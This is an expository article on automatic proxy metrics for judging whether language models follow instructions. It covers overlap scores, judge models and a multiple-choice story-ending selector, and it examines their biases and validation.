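# Proxy metrics for evaluating instruction-following in language models

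## Following an instruction and the need for stand-in scores

A proxy metric for instruction-following is an automatic score that stands in for a person's judgement of whether a language model did what someone asked. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and most people know it as a chat assistant. Its developers want to know how often it does as asked, whether a new version does so more often than the old one, and which requests go wrong. People could answer these questions by reading the replies, but reading is slow and costs money, and every new version brings thousands of new replies. Developers therefore rely mostly on automatic scores and hope that the scores agree with what a reader would have decided.

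Suppose a caretaker types: "Write a notice of under 50 words telling residents that the water will be off on Tuesday from nine until noon. Keep it friendly." The whole request is the *instruction*, and the text the model returns is the *response*. The instruction contains three *constraints*, requirements that a reader can check separately. One is countable (under 50 words), one concerns content (the water, the day, the hours) and one concerns tone. *Compliance* means that the response does what the instruction asked, as competent readers would judge it, so a friendly 40-word notice that leaves out the hours does not comply.

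Real instructions range from a single line to the page-long guidelines that companies write for hired annotators. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) sorts the constraints in 500 instructions into five types: content, linguistic (such as Victorian English), style, format and number. The types matter here because a few lines of code can count words, but no one has similarly short code for checking whether a response is friendly.

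Compliance is easy to confuse with other strengths of a text. A text is fluent if its sentences read naturally and coherent if they connect logically, but an 80-word notice can be both and still break the word limit. Factual correctness is also separate from compliance. If the caretaker has the wrong day, a notice that announces Tuesday as instructed complies but misinforms the residents. The distinction is less clear when the instruction is itself a question, since the person asking presumably wants a true answer. Qin and colleagues left truthfulness out of their measure. General quality is vaguer and covers anything a reader might like about the text.

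In practice, responses can score high on one of these properties and low on another. In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024) had three people rate responses from twelve combinations of model, training data and language. Naturalness scored 98 or 99 out of 100 for every combination, so a metric that measured only fluency would have rated them all near the maximum. Relatedness, which included keeping to the required format, ranged from 65 to 81, and correctness from 32 to 47.

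People also seem to agree more about compliance than about quality. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) define instruction-following as correctly parsing an open-ended instruction and adhering to its requirements. They built pairs of responses in which one follows the instruction and the other doesn't, though the second often has a more engaging tone. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of the pairs, compared with 66% and 63% on two earlier datasets of general preferences, where chance agreement would be 50%. Part of that gap exists because Zeng and colleagues threw out or rewrote pairs with no objective winner.

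### Direct judgement and its price

The obvious way to measure compliance is *direct judgement*, in which a person reads the instruction and the response and decides whether the response complies. Efrat and Levy (2020), in *The Turking Test*, did this for GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that predated training on instructions. They gave it the kind of guidelines that crowd workers get. In one task, it had to read a photo's caption and write three sentences, one definitely true of the photo, one possibly true and one definitely false. In two others, it had to write questions about a Wikipedia paragraph or a news summary. Ten college graduates judged 500 outputs per task.

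Efrat and Levy made their evaluation lenient. GPT-2 rarely stopped when it had finished, so they accepted an output if its beginning would have passed on its own. They also let the model start with an introductory line. They tuned the wording of the instructions by hand, then reported the score from the best text-generation method for each task. They also reduced the Wikipedia task from five questions with answers to three without answers.

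None of it helped much. The judges accepted 0.4% of the captions, 0.2% of the Wikipedia questions and 4.2% of the news questions. On a much simpler task, writing the *n*th word of a sentence, GPT-2 scored 2.0%, while always answering "the" would have scored 6.4%.

Two details of this study apply to any evaluation by people. Efrat and Levy also tried a softer criterion, "form consistency", which requires only that the output would have been right for *some* caption or paragraph. On samples of 50 outputs, the rates rose to 12%, 6% and 22%. So the figure depends heavily on what the judges have to decide, and a proxy depends on the criterion used for whichever human labels its builder treats as the truth. The second detail is that annotators agreed on 98% of a sample, which means little when nearly everything fails, because two people who each accepted 2% of outputs at random would agree about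 96% of the time.

Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023) recount in *Large Language Model Instruction Following* that researchers responded to failures like GPT-2's by training models on large collections of instructions. The trained models could then follow instructions for tasks they had never seen. This improvement made direct judgement harder, because a reader now has to find the one broken requirement in an otherwise good reply instead of quickly rejecting gibberish.

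Human evaluation has also become more expensive, because the differences worth detecting are now small. Qin and colleagues compared the cost of labelling 250 responses (50 instructions, five models). Labels from three experts cost $1,416 and required 24 hours of work. Crowd workers cost $187.50 and matched the experts' majority on 84% of labels. GPT-4, used as a judge, cost $19.40, took an hour and matched on 89%. If two models truly comply 90% and 92% of the time, evaluators must judge about 1,600 responses from each before the two-point gap reaches twice its standard error. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2024) paid $0.76 for two crowd ratings of each response in *HELM Instruct*. At that price, the comparison would cost about $2,400, and it would have to be repeated for each new version of either model.

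### Why word overlap is a poor stand-in

The older automatic scores compare a response with one or more *references*, which are example answers prepared in advance. ROUGE-L, a typical example, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. If that sequence has *L* words, and the response and the reference have *m* and *n* words, the balanced version of the score is 2*L*/(*m* + *n*).

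If the reference is "The water will be off on Tuesday morning", the response "Expect dry taps on Tuesday before noon" shares only "on Tuesday" with it and scores 4/15, or 0.27. The response "The water will be off on Thursday morning" shares seven of its eight words with the reference and scores 0.88, even though it gives the wrong day. The useful response scores about a third as high as the wrong one.

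Overlap scores become less reliable as the number of acceptable answers grows. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a request for a weekend activity. If the reference is about sports, a suggestion to have dinner with friends scores close to zero. For a task like writing a title, no list of references could cover all the good answers. Doostmohammadi and colleagues measured how often ROUGE-L ordered pairs of responses the same way human raters did, ties included. On English tasks, the rate was 0.90 for short answers and 0.48 for long ones. A response can also score well without answering the question. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), repeating the question five times earned a ROUGE-L score competitive with real systems.

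There is fairly strong evidence that overlap scores work better than their reputation suggests, provided that strong models have already answered the same question. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU, an overlap score from machine translation, on pairs of chatbot responses that users had voted on. With five references written by other language models, BLEU scored the users' preferred response higher 74.2% of the time. That is within a few points of a large model trained to predict human preferences, and above the 65.1% achieved by always picking the longer response. With a single reference from a weak model, BLEU's agreement with users fell to 60.9%, below the length rule. The votes also record which response people liked, which doesn't depend only on whether it followed the instruction.

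### Three kinds of proxy

Most of the scores discussed below don't compare the response word for word with a reference text. A *selector* takes a context, an instruction (often rephrased as a question) and several candidate texts, and chooses the candidate that fits best. One candidate is the response being tested, and the others are *distractors*, or wrong options. The response passes if the selector chooses it. Hida, Ohmura and Sekiya (2024) scored story endings this way in *Evaluation of Instruction-Following Ability for Large Language Models on Story-Ending Generation*.

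A *verifier* is an ordinary program that takes the response and one constraint with its settings, such as "fewer than 50 words", and returns true or false. The same input always gives the same verdict, and anyone can read the code to see why. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from 25 types of constraint that a program can check this way. They give "write with a funny tone" as an example of one that it can't, because the standard is unclear. A verifier could count the words in the caretaker's notice and search it for "Tuesday", but it couldn't judge whether the notice is friendly.

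A *judge model* is a language model that takes in an instruction, one or more responses and a prompt explaining what to decide. It outputs a verdict, which may be a yes or no, a score out of five or a preference between two responses. Some designs break the instruction into a checklist and have the judge assess each item in turn. Judge models are popular mainly because they can be applied to any constraint that someone can put into words, including tone. But because the evaluator is also a language model, it makes its own errors, which nobody can find by reading code.

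### Two ways of being right

A good proxy agrees with people about single responses and ranks models as people would. A proxy can do one of these well without doing the other well, as the invented figures below show. In this example, three models each answer 100 instructions, and people and two proxies judge every response.

| Model | Compliant, according to people | Passed by proxy P | P agrees with people on | Passed by proxy Q | Q agrees with people on |
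|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 62 | 70 | 65 | 85 |
| B | 70 | 58 | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| C | 60 | 54 | 70 | 75 | 85 |

Proxy P accepts 70% of compliant responses (its *sensitivity*) and rejects 70% of non-compliant ones (its *specificity*), whichever model wrote them. It misjudges 30% of all responses but still ranks the three models correctly, because its error rates are the same for each model. These errors shrink the gap between A and C from 20 points to 8, so a small sample could easily miss it.

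Proxy Q's judgments match people's on 90% of responses overall, but it ranks the models in reverse order. Its only mistakes on A are rejecting good responses, and its only mistakes on C are accepting bad ones. This could happen if Q scored long, courteous text too highly and C wrote a lot of it.

Something close to Q exists. *AlpacaEval*, a software package that compares models by way of a judge model's preferences, comes with a table of evaluators tested against human ones. A rule that always prefers the longer response agrees with the majority of human annotators 62.2% of the time. A single human annotator manages 65.7%, so on individual pairs the rule looks almost human. But the rule's ranking of models has a correlation of only 0.27 with the human ranking, on a scale where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation. (There were only nine models, so the exact figure is shaky.)

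*HELM Instruct* provides evidence in the other direction. GPT-4's ratings of single responses correlated with those of two groups of human raters at 0.66 and 0.56. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the ratings over each dataset, the correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.90. These are averages over datasets and not rankings of models, but scattered errors cancel in an average, which is also why proxy P is still useful.

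How far one can count on that cancelling seems to depend on the judge. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five current judge models decide 4,000 contests between chatbots that users had already voted on. Agreement with the users on single contests was low for every judge, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.05 and 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement with the users' ranking of the nine chatbots varied far more. Two judges ordered all but 2 of the 36 pairs as the users did, while the worst judge got 15 pairs the wrong way round. Han and Kim had predicted that rankings would generally hold up despite weak agreement on single contests, but their data did not support this. Each contest carried only one user's vote, so some of the disagreement is probably noise in the votes, which again record preference rather than compliance.

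Using a proxy to filter out individual bad responses therefore requires evidence on the first question, and using one to choose between models requires evidence on the second. The two uses may also require different human labels. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of how researchers validate automatic scores for long answers, finds that asking people which of two responses they prefer works well enough for comparing whole systems. For checking a particular metric, it recommends giving annotators instructions that mirror the automatic evaluator's.

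## Building a multiple-choice selector that scores generated text

Hida and colleagues built their story-ending selector from an existing reading-comprehension test. They ask a language model to write its own answer to a four-choice question, then replace the correct choice with the model's answer. The model's Instruction Following Score is how often the selector picks that answer.

### The test and the selector

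The underlying test, from *Possible Stories* (Ashida and Sugawara, 2022), has 4,533 questions about 1,313 four-sentence stories. Each story has four possible one-sentence endings, one from the original story and three written by crowd workers. Workers then wrote questions that only one of the four endings answers, so an ending that is right for one question can be wrong for another.

In one story, Cindy plants vegetable seedlings. She knows that hungry groundhogs live in the area, so she puts up a short fence. The four endings are, in brief:

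- A: The groundhogs climb over the fence and eat the seedlings.
- B: The fence keeps ground animals out, but something is still eating the vegetables.
- C: Cindy puts spikes on the fence, and they work.
- D: No groundhogs get over the fence, and Cindy has a good harvest.

One question asks what would most likely happen if there were other hungry animals, and the answer is B. Another asks for the most positive outcome for Cindy's crops, and the answer is D.

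Ashida and Sugawara had three more workers check each question and kept it only if most of them chose the answer its writer intended. When new workers took the finished test, their majority vote matched the answer key 92.5% of the time, so the key is probably debatable for a few percent of the questions.

The selector is a DeBERTa model, a fairly small pretrained model that reads text but doesn't write it. Such a model usually answers a multiple-choice question by reading the story, the question and one option together and producing a single number. It does this for each option and chooses the one with the highest number. Training adjusts the model until the correct option tends to get the highest number.

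Training for this particular test makes a large difference. Ashida and Sugawara's best model got 60.2% of the questions right when it was trained only on RACE, a collection of school English exams, and 92.1% when it was also trained on the story questions, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Hida and colleagues therefore used half of the dataset to build the selector, with 1,690 questions for training, 240 for validation and 338 for testing. That left 333 test questions for scoring language models. This split seems more cautious than necessary, because no story appears in both the training and the test portions of the original dataset. Someone rebuilding the selector could probably train it on all 3,404 training questions and still score models on unseen stories.

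Hida and colleagues' finished selector was 86.7% accurate, but it is unclear which version of DeBERTa they trained. They write that they chose DeBERTa because it was the most accurate model in the dataset's own paper. That was the large version, which scored 88.5% without training on RACE. But they link to the base version, and Ashida and Sugawara got only 81.5% from that size, even with twice as much training data. Hida and colleagues may have used the large version, or given the base version extra training on RACE. Anyone who uses the linked model should measure the resulting selector's accuracy before comparing its scores with the published ones, since a less accurate selector would miss more good endings.

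### From question to score

Hida and colleagues turn a question into an instruction by putting it into a fixed prompt with the story. In the prompt, they tell the language model to write a one-sentence ending of at most ten words that follows the story and could answer the question. The prompt includes none of the four existing endings.

Its new ending then replaces the correct option. The selector receives the story, the original question, the new ending and the three remaining options, and picks one. If *p*ᵢ is the position that the selector picks for question *i*, and *g*ᵢ is the position where the correct ending used to be, the score over *n* questions is

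Instruction Following Score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ 𝟙[*p*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ]

where 𝟙[…] is 1 if the two positions match and 0 if they don't. In other words, the score is the share of questions on which the selector picks the model's ending.

For the question about the most positive outcome for Cindy's crops, a model might write "Cindy's vegetables won first prize at the fair." This ending replaces option D, and the selector should prefer it to A, B and C, so the model gets a point. If the model instead writes "Cindy checked the fence every morning", the selector should pick C, where the spikes work, because that is now the most positive outcome. The model then gets no point. The right choice is less clear if the model writes "Most of Cindy's lettuce survived". Many readers would accept this as an answer, but C is arguably better news for the crops.

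The third ending shows that the selector only compares endings with one another. It has to choose one of the four options even if none fits or two do, whereas the workers who checked the original questions could report either problem. An ending that only half follows the instruction will pass if the other three options are worse, and a compliant one will fail if another option suits the question better. The score therefore depends on the wrong options as well as on the model under test.

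The conversion also leaves some odd instructions, because the workers wrote their questions for readers who could see four endings. One of the questions about Cindy begins "Which one of the following", and a question about another story asks which ending involves the most conflict. A language model writing its own ending can reasonably take the second question as a request for a lot of conflict, but it can't tell how much is enough without seeing the other three endings. Hida and colleagues acknowledge that people often phrase requests to a writing assistant as commands instead of questions, and they didn't test that style.

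### What the scores measured

Hida and colleagues scored nine models: GPT-3.5, five sizes of Google's FLAN-T5, and three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. All of them are long out of date, so the scores are now mainly useful for studying the metric. The table also includes the average length of the endings and a measure of how much they varied.

| Who wrote the ending | Instruction Following Score | Average words | Dissimilarity |
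|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-small | 0.399 | 10.3 | 0.427 |
| FLAN-T5-base | 0.576 | 7.8 | 0.564 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.660 | 7.8 | 0.608 |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.684 | 8.9 | 0.568 |
| FLAN-T5-xxl | 0.753 | 7.8 | 0.596 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.858 | 13.1 | 0.629 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.867 | 11.5 | 0.669 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.891 | 13.2 | 0.603 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.891 | 17.3 | 0.538 |
| People (the original correct options) | 0.868 | 15.1 | 0.720 |

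In the FLAN-T5 rows, the score rises with every increase in model size. This is encouraging for the metric because these models differ mainly in size, and larger models in a family usually follow instructions better.

The 86.8% in the bottom row is the selector's accuracy on these 333 questions. Hida and colleagues left the correct options in place and ran the selector on the ordinary test, which is why the figure almost equals the 0.867 they report for the selector itself. Two small models from 2023 score slightly higher, but this doesn't show that they follow the instructions more often than people do. Nearly all the human endings comply, because the workers who checked the questions agreed that they were the right answers. The selector picked 289 of these endings and missed 44. Nearly all of the misses are the selector's mistakes, and the exceptions are the few questions with a debatable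 answer key.

So a model can score above 0.868 without complying more often than people do, if its endings are easier for the selector to recognise. This is quite likely, because people wrote the human endings before the questions existed. The person who wrote ending D didn't know that someone would ask about the most positive outcome for the crops, whereas the language model is given the question and can write an ending that answers it explicitly.

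In an example from Hida and colleagues, Kate and Jan are drinking soda, and Jan laughs until it comes out of her nose. One question is what most likely happened if Jan was very self-conscious. In the human ending, Jan's whole face turned red with embarrassment. Mistral-7B's ending begins "Jan's self-consciousness led her to hide her embarrassing soda-nose laugh". Both endings comply, but Mistral's repeats the key term from the question and several details from the story.

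This kind of repetition could well help. A crude rule that Ashida and Sugawara tried, picking the option most similar in meaning to the story and question, was right 37.3% of the time, well above chance. No one has measured how much repetition helps with the trained selector. In any case, Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B lead the human endings by eight questions out of 333, which could easily be chance.

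The selector also makes more mistakes on some kinds of instructions than on others. Ashida and Sugawara sorted their questions by how much better people did than five trained models. Questions about characters' motives and reactions were among the harder ones for the models, while questions about cause and effect were easier. In one of their examples, DeBERTa-large fails two questions, one asking for the most negative ending and the other for the ending with the most conflict. Overall accuracy therefore probably overstates how well the selector judges instructions about feelings or tone.

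Low scores also need careful interpretation. People wrote all the endings in the selector's training data, but the selector still returns an answer when a weak model produces text that looks nothing like them. *The Illusion of Control* (2026), a paper about steering the attributes of generated reviews, documents a classifier that falls back on a default label when the text is badly degraded, and adds a judge model as a check for this reason. Hida and colleagues' selector may do something similar with garbled endings, so it is hard to know how much of FLAN-T5-small's 0.399 score comes from following instructions.

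### A length limit that nobody checked

The prompt limited endings to ten words to make the comparison fair. Without a limit, the four non-FLAN models wrote 25 to 38 words on average, and Hida and colleagues point out that a longer ending has more room for the information the question asks about.

All four of these models shortened their endings, but their averages stayed above ten words. Mistral-7B exceeded the word limit by the most, averaging 17.3 words, and still tied for the top score. The selector's input contains the original question but not the prompt that sets the limit, so even a 25-word ending can pass.

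Most of the FLAN-T5 models averaged under ten words, but this is weak evidence that they followed the limit. FLAN-T5-base averaged 7.8 words with a ten-word limit, a fifteen-word limit and no limit.

Every model whose endings averaged more than 11 words scored at least 0.858, and every model with shorter endings scored 0.753 or less. But the models that wrote more were also mostly newer and better, so length may not have driven the scores. It can't explain the differences within the FLAN-T5 family, where the smallest model wrote the longest endings and scored lowest. Llama3-8B also came within a few hundredths of Mistral-7B with endings a third shorter. Length therefore probably explains little of the large gap between old and new models, but it could explain a gap as small as the one between Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B.

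Hida and colleagues generated endings with no limit and with limits of 15 and 10 words, but they published selector scores only for the 10-word limit. Scoring all three groups would have shown how many points a model gains just by writing more. For a new selector, the simplest precaution is to count the words with a program and report the result separately. One could then also compare models only on endings of similar length.

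### Checking that different instructions give different endings

The score looks at one instruction at a time, but a writer who asks for a sad ending and then a funny one wants two different endings. Hida and colleagues added a second measure for this, which they call *dissimilarity*. They pass each ending through LaBSE, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers (a vector) so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For two endings to the same story, written for different questions, with vectors *v*₁ and *v*₂,

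dissimilarity = 1 − cos(*v*₁, *v*₂)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, so two identical endings get a dissimilarity of 0. The published figure for each model is the average over all such pairs.

Llama3-8B had the most varied endings of the nine models, at 0.669. Mistral-7B scored highest for following instructions but second to last for variety, at 0.538. This may be partly because it often repeats details from the story, since two endings that both mention Jan, the soda and her nose will have similar vectors even if the events in them differ. A second embedding model gave lower figures throughout, but Llama3-8B still ranked first and Mistral-7B second to last.

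The human endings are the most varied by either measure, but Ashida and Sugawara deliberately chose sets of endings that differed a good deal from one another, so the figure of 0.720 shouldn't serve as a target for models.

Dissimilarity also doesn't measure whether a model followed the instructions. A model that wrote two very different endings to the same story would score well even if neither had anything to do with the questions. Two questions about the same story also sometimes have the same answer, so similar endings can be correct. The measure is useful mainly as a warning sign. If a model has a high Instruction Following Score and very low dissimilarity, someone should read its endings to check whether it writes nearly the same thing every time.

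### Forty-five endings and two raters

To test whether the selector's choices matched human judgment, Hida and colleagues took 45 endings, 25 that the selector had picked and 20 that it had not. The endings came from FLAN-T5-xxl, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B, GPT-3.5 and the human-written set. Two in-house annotators, both native English speakers, rated each ending from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence with the story and instruction-following.

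The endings the selector picked averaged 4.10 for instruction-following, and the others averaged 3.05. The two groups were within 0.05 points of each other for fluency and coherence. The similar fluency scores are the most useful result, because a selector that simply picked well-written sentences would have produced a gap there.

A screenshot of the rating page shows an ending that illustrates the difference. Anna has just made her school's gymnastics team, and the question asks what could happen if her teammates were mean. The ending is "Anna's confidence wavered, but she persevered with her teammates' support." It is fluent and ten words long, but the teammates in it are kind, not mean.

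Hida and colleagues then tried three other evaluators on the same 45 endings. Each evaluator sorted the endings into those that followed the instruction and those that didn't. The gap is the difference between the two groups' average human ratings.

| Evaluator | Rated by people, if accepted | Rated by people, if rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.05 | 2.88 | 1.17 |
| DeBERTa selector | 4.10 | 3.05 | 1.05 |
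| GPT-3.5 | 3.81 | 3.12 | 0.69 |
| BERT | 3.80 | 3.55 | 0.25 |

BERT is an older model, and here it only predicted whether the ending was a likely next sentence, so its poor result is unsurprising. The result does show that general next-sentence prediction isn't enough for this task.

Hida and colleagues published average ratings for 45 endings without any measure of spread. If the ratings of individual endings had a standard deviation of about one point, which is a guess, each gap would have a standard error of about 0.3. The selector's gap of 1.05 would then be very unlikely to be chance, but BERT's gap of 0.25 and GPT-4's lead of 0.12 over the selector could easily be. So the check is good evidence that the selector picks up something about instruction-following, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 does this better.

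Average ratings also don't show how often the selector is wrong. The passed-over endings averaged 3.05, and a 3 in the rating guide means following the instruction "moderately well, capturing some main points", so many of them may have been acceptable. Estimating sensitivity and specificity requires a yes-or-no human verdict on each ending.

The two raters didn't agree closely. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.36 for instruction-following and only 0.19 for coherence. The expert annotators in Zeng and colleagues' study agreed far more often, but they were comparing two responses, one of which clearly broke the instruction. Judging whether a single sentence describes what would "most likely" happen to a self-conscious girl is more a matter of taste. Given this disagreement, a third rater could have moved the averages noticeably.

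Ranking models depends most on whether the selector makes the same kinds of mistakes on every model's endings, and the check is weakest at testing this. It used 45 endings from five sources, and about nine per source would hardly reveal whether the selector unduly favored Mistral-7B's long sentences. The raters also couldn't have caught violations of the word limit, because the instruction they saw, as shown in the published screenshot, omitted it.

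Hida and colleagues preferred their selector to GPT-4 because GPT-4 cost more, nobody outside OpenAI could inspect it, and it could change without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. These were good reasons in 2024, but they are weaker now that capable judge models are available to download, since a downloaded model doesn't change. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), for instance, uses Gemma-3-12b-it, a downloadable Google model, to judge whether stories have the characters, setting and style specified in the prompt. This method needs no training data or wrong options, and it works on whole stories, whereas Hida and colleagues tested their selector only on single sentences.

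### Later uses of the one-in-four format

Other researchers don't seem to have adopted the Instruction Following Score, but its format of one good text among three bad ones has become common for testing evaluators. Researchers use it especially to test *reward models*, which score the quality of a response and which developers use to train language models.

The best-known example is *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which includes 160 questions about following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. A program sorted the responses so that each question has one that obeys the constraint and three that don't. Of the leading models listed, the best picked the right response 66.3% of the time, and many scored between 35% and 55%. The same models scored much higher, from 80.5% to 98.4%, at spotting off-topic responses. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still uses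 the benchmark to test newer judging methods.

These results suggest that a selector's accuracy on one kind of instruction poorly predicts its accuracy on another. Hida and colleagues' selector correctly answered roughly 87% of questions about plots and characters, but it might not do as well on word limits or forbidden letters.

The closest successor in fiction is *StoryAlign*, by Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026). They collected 1,133 sets of four stories, each with one story that people prefer. The best existing model, GPT-4o, chose that story 66.3% of the time (the match with the figure above is a coincidence). They then trained their own selector on about 100,000 pairs of stories, and its accuracy was 75.0%. Like the DeBERTa selector, it scores each text and picks the highest. But it learned from what people like, including which stories had more readers on a literary website, so it measures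 preference more than compliance. On the 136 sets where the deciding factor was relevance, the factor closest to compliance, its accuracy was 69.1%, compared with 67.6% for GPT-4o.

They found that existing reward models did much worse when the preferred story was by a person and the rejected ones were by language models, so these reward models seem to favour machine-written text. In Hida and colleagues' set-up, the selector chooses between the model's ending and three wrong options written by people. A selector with the same bias would pick the model's ending too often and inflate every score. The DeBERTa selector learned only from human endings and may not share this bias. To test for it, a builder could have a language model rewrite the three wrong options in its own style, without changing what happens in them, and check whether the scores fall.

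The task can also be reversed. In *Find the Intention of Instruction* (2024), the model under test gets one response and several instructions, and has to pick the instruction that produced it. The paper uses this to test how well language models understand instructions, but the same setup could score story endings. Most stories in Ashida and Sugawara's dataset have three or four questions, so a selector could read a generated ending and pick the question it was meant to answer. A model that wrote the same bland ending every time would score badly, because the selector couldn't tell which question each copy belonged to. The test would have to leave out questions that share an answer.

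## Choosing the wrong options and testing what the selector relies on

The caretaker's notice shows how much a selector's result can depend on the wrong options. Suppose a model writes a friendly notice of under 50 words that gives Tuesday as the day of the water cut but leaves out the hours. The table gives made-up selector scores for this notice and a complete one, with two sets of wrong options.

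| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete notice | 6.0 |
| Notice without the hours | 3.5 |
| Easy distractor: new rules for the bicycle room | −1.5 |
| Easy distractor: a lost cat | −2.0 |
| Easy distractor: a change of bin day | −3.0 |
| Hard distractor: complete but curt | 4.5 |
| Hard distractor: complete and friendly, but 80 words long | 4.2 |
| Hard distractor: complete and friendly, but for Thursday | 4.0 |

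The notice without the hours beats the easy distractors by five points, so it passes, as the complete notice would. But it scores below all the hard distractors, while the complete notice still beats them.

Hard distractors don't entirely solve the problem, because the selector still has to rank one failure against another. Readers disagree about whether a curt notice is better than one that omits the hours. A flawed response can still pass if its fault is milder than those of the other three options.

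The selector's confidence doesn't reveal any of this. Selectors usually turn their scores *s*ᵢ into probabilities with the softmax formula:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between the options' scores. In the example, the incomplete notice gets 99% against the easy distractors, while the complete notice gets only 66% against the hard ones.

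### Wrong endings that sound wrong

Distractors can also be too easy because of how people write them. The best-known case is the Story Cloze Test, which draws on the same collection of five-sentence stories as Possible Stories. A system reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses between a right and a wrong ending. The same worker wrote both endings, so differences between authors couldn't reveal the answer. Its creators also tried nine simple methods, and all scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

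The endings still contained clues to the right answer. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) trained a simple classifier using only the length of each ending and the short sequences of words and characters in it. Without access to the story, the classifier picked the right ending 72.4% of the time, about two points below the best system then available.

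Right endings were slightly longer than wrong ones (8.75 words against 8.47) and had more pronouns and exclamation marks, while wrong endings had more negative words such as "hates". Schwartz and colleagues call these differences style, and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with grammatical labels in the word sequences. But the character sequences, which were the most useful feature, still contain pieces of the original words, so some of the 72.4% may come from what the endings were about.

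*Story Cloze Ending Selection Baselines and Data Examination* (Mihaylov and Frank, 2017) reports much the same result. A classifier scored 70.7% from the endings alone and 72.4% when it also had the story.

A selector trained on such pairs would be a poor proxy. If it compared a generated ending with a human-written wrong one, it would often select an ordinary cheerful sentence, whatever the instruction was.

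Mihaylov and Frank took wrong endings for their training data from other stories, trying both random endings and endings that shared nouns and pronouns with the story. Their neural model then scored close to chance on the real test. The network was small by today's standards, and a modern one might learn more from the same data. Still, the result suggests that a selector should train on the kind of distractors it will face when it scores.

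Possible Stories avoids the problem by having no inherently wrong endings. An ending that is right for one question is usually wrong for another, so its wording can't show whether it is the answer.

The dataset's published counts show how strong this protection is. Someone who knew which ending in each story answered the most questions, and always chose it, would still get only about half of the questions right.

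Ashida and Sugawara also looked for words that appeared unusually often in correct options. They found 12 at the 1% significance level and none after correcting for the number of words they tested. In CosmosQA, another multiple-choice dataset, the same procedure turned up 421 such words before the correction and 84 after it.

### A selector that hardly needs the story

The most informative check is to remove parts of the input and see how far accuracy falls. Ashida and Sugawara did this with DeBERTa-large on their own dataset and on three others. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy on a four-option question.

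| Dataset | Full input | Options only | No question | No story or passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible Stories | 88.5% | 29.1% | 33.4% | 86.4% |
| RACE (school English exams) | 87.9% | 46.6% | 69.8% | 60.1% |
| QuAIL | 81.7% | 39.6% | 58.3% | 51.8% |
| CosmosQA | 87.8% | 57.2% | 59.4% | 72.5% |

The "options only" and "no question" columns are encouraging for using Possible Stories to measure instruction-following. Given only the options, the model did little better than guessing on Possible Stories, but it got more than half of the CosmosQA questions right. Without the question, its accuracy on Possible Stories fell by 55 points, so the right choice depends heavily on the question.

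The "no story" column is much less encouraging, because removing the story lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points, or about 14 of the 671 test questions. The small drop seems to follow from the test's design. All four endings are plausible continuations, so the story seldom helps anyone choose between them. One question writer complained that it was practically impossible to write questions that anyone older than a small child would need the story to answer.

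A selector trained on this data probably can't catch endings that contradict the story, because its training never required it to. For example, when asked for the most positive outcome for Cindy's crops, a model might write "Cindy was glad she had never built a fence, because her harvest was huge." This ending answers the question, but in the story Cindy did put up a fence.

No one seems to have tested such contradictions directly. Human raters in Hida and colleagues' study judged the endings the selector picked to be no more coherent with the story than those it rejected, which fits the suspicion. But that check was small, and nearly all the endings may have been coherent anyway.

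A removal test measures different things depending on whether the selector is retrained. Blanking out the story for a trained selector shows how much that selector uses it. Training a new selector without the story shows only how much the story is needed to do well on the data, and the selector trained on the full input may have learned to use the story a little more than it needed to. A builder who wants to know what a particular selector relies on should therefore blank out its inputs without retraining it.

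The removal tests are also relevant to the concern that an ending can pass by echoing the question. Ashida and Sugawara's crude similarity rule got 47.1% of the answers right when it compared the options with the question alone, about ten percentage points more than when it also used the story. A trained selector could easily have learned to rely on similarity to the question too.

If contradictions matter, the obvious remedy is to add distractors that conflict with the story. A builder could make one for each question by changing one fact in the correct ending. The selector would be trained on both versions and would need the story to tell them apart. Someone would need to check the altered endings, since a careless change could leave two acceptable answers.

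### How close the wrong options should be

The clearest measurement of how much distractors matter comes from the reversed task of matching a response to its instruction. The benchmark in *Find the Intention of Instruction*, called IoInst, has 631 responses and four candidate instructions for each. There are three versions of the benchmark, and only the wrong instructions differ between them:

- *Random:* three instructions drawn at random from a pool.
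- *Similar:* the three instructions in the pool that are closest in meaning to the right one.
- *One requirement changed:* the same request four times, each with an extra requirement that a program can check. The response meets one of these requirements and breaks the other three.

For example, the response in the third version could be a 70-word story about a lazy elephant. The right instruction could ask for the story in more than 50 words. The wrong ones could ask for the same story in fewer than 50 words, without commas, or in more than five sentences.

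| Model | Random | Similar | One requirement changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 92.3% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.5% | 84.3% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.7% | 68.2% | 23.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 52.5% | 49.5% | 51.5% |

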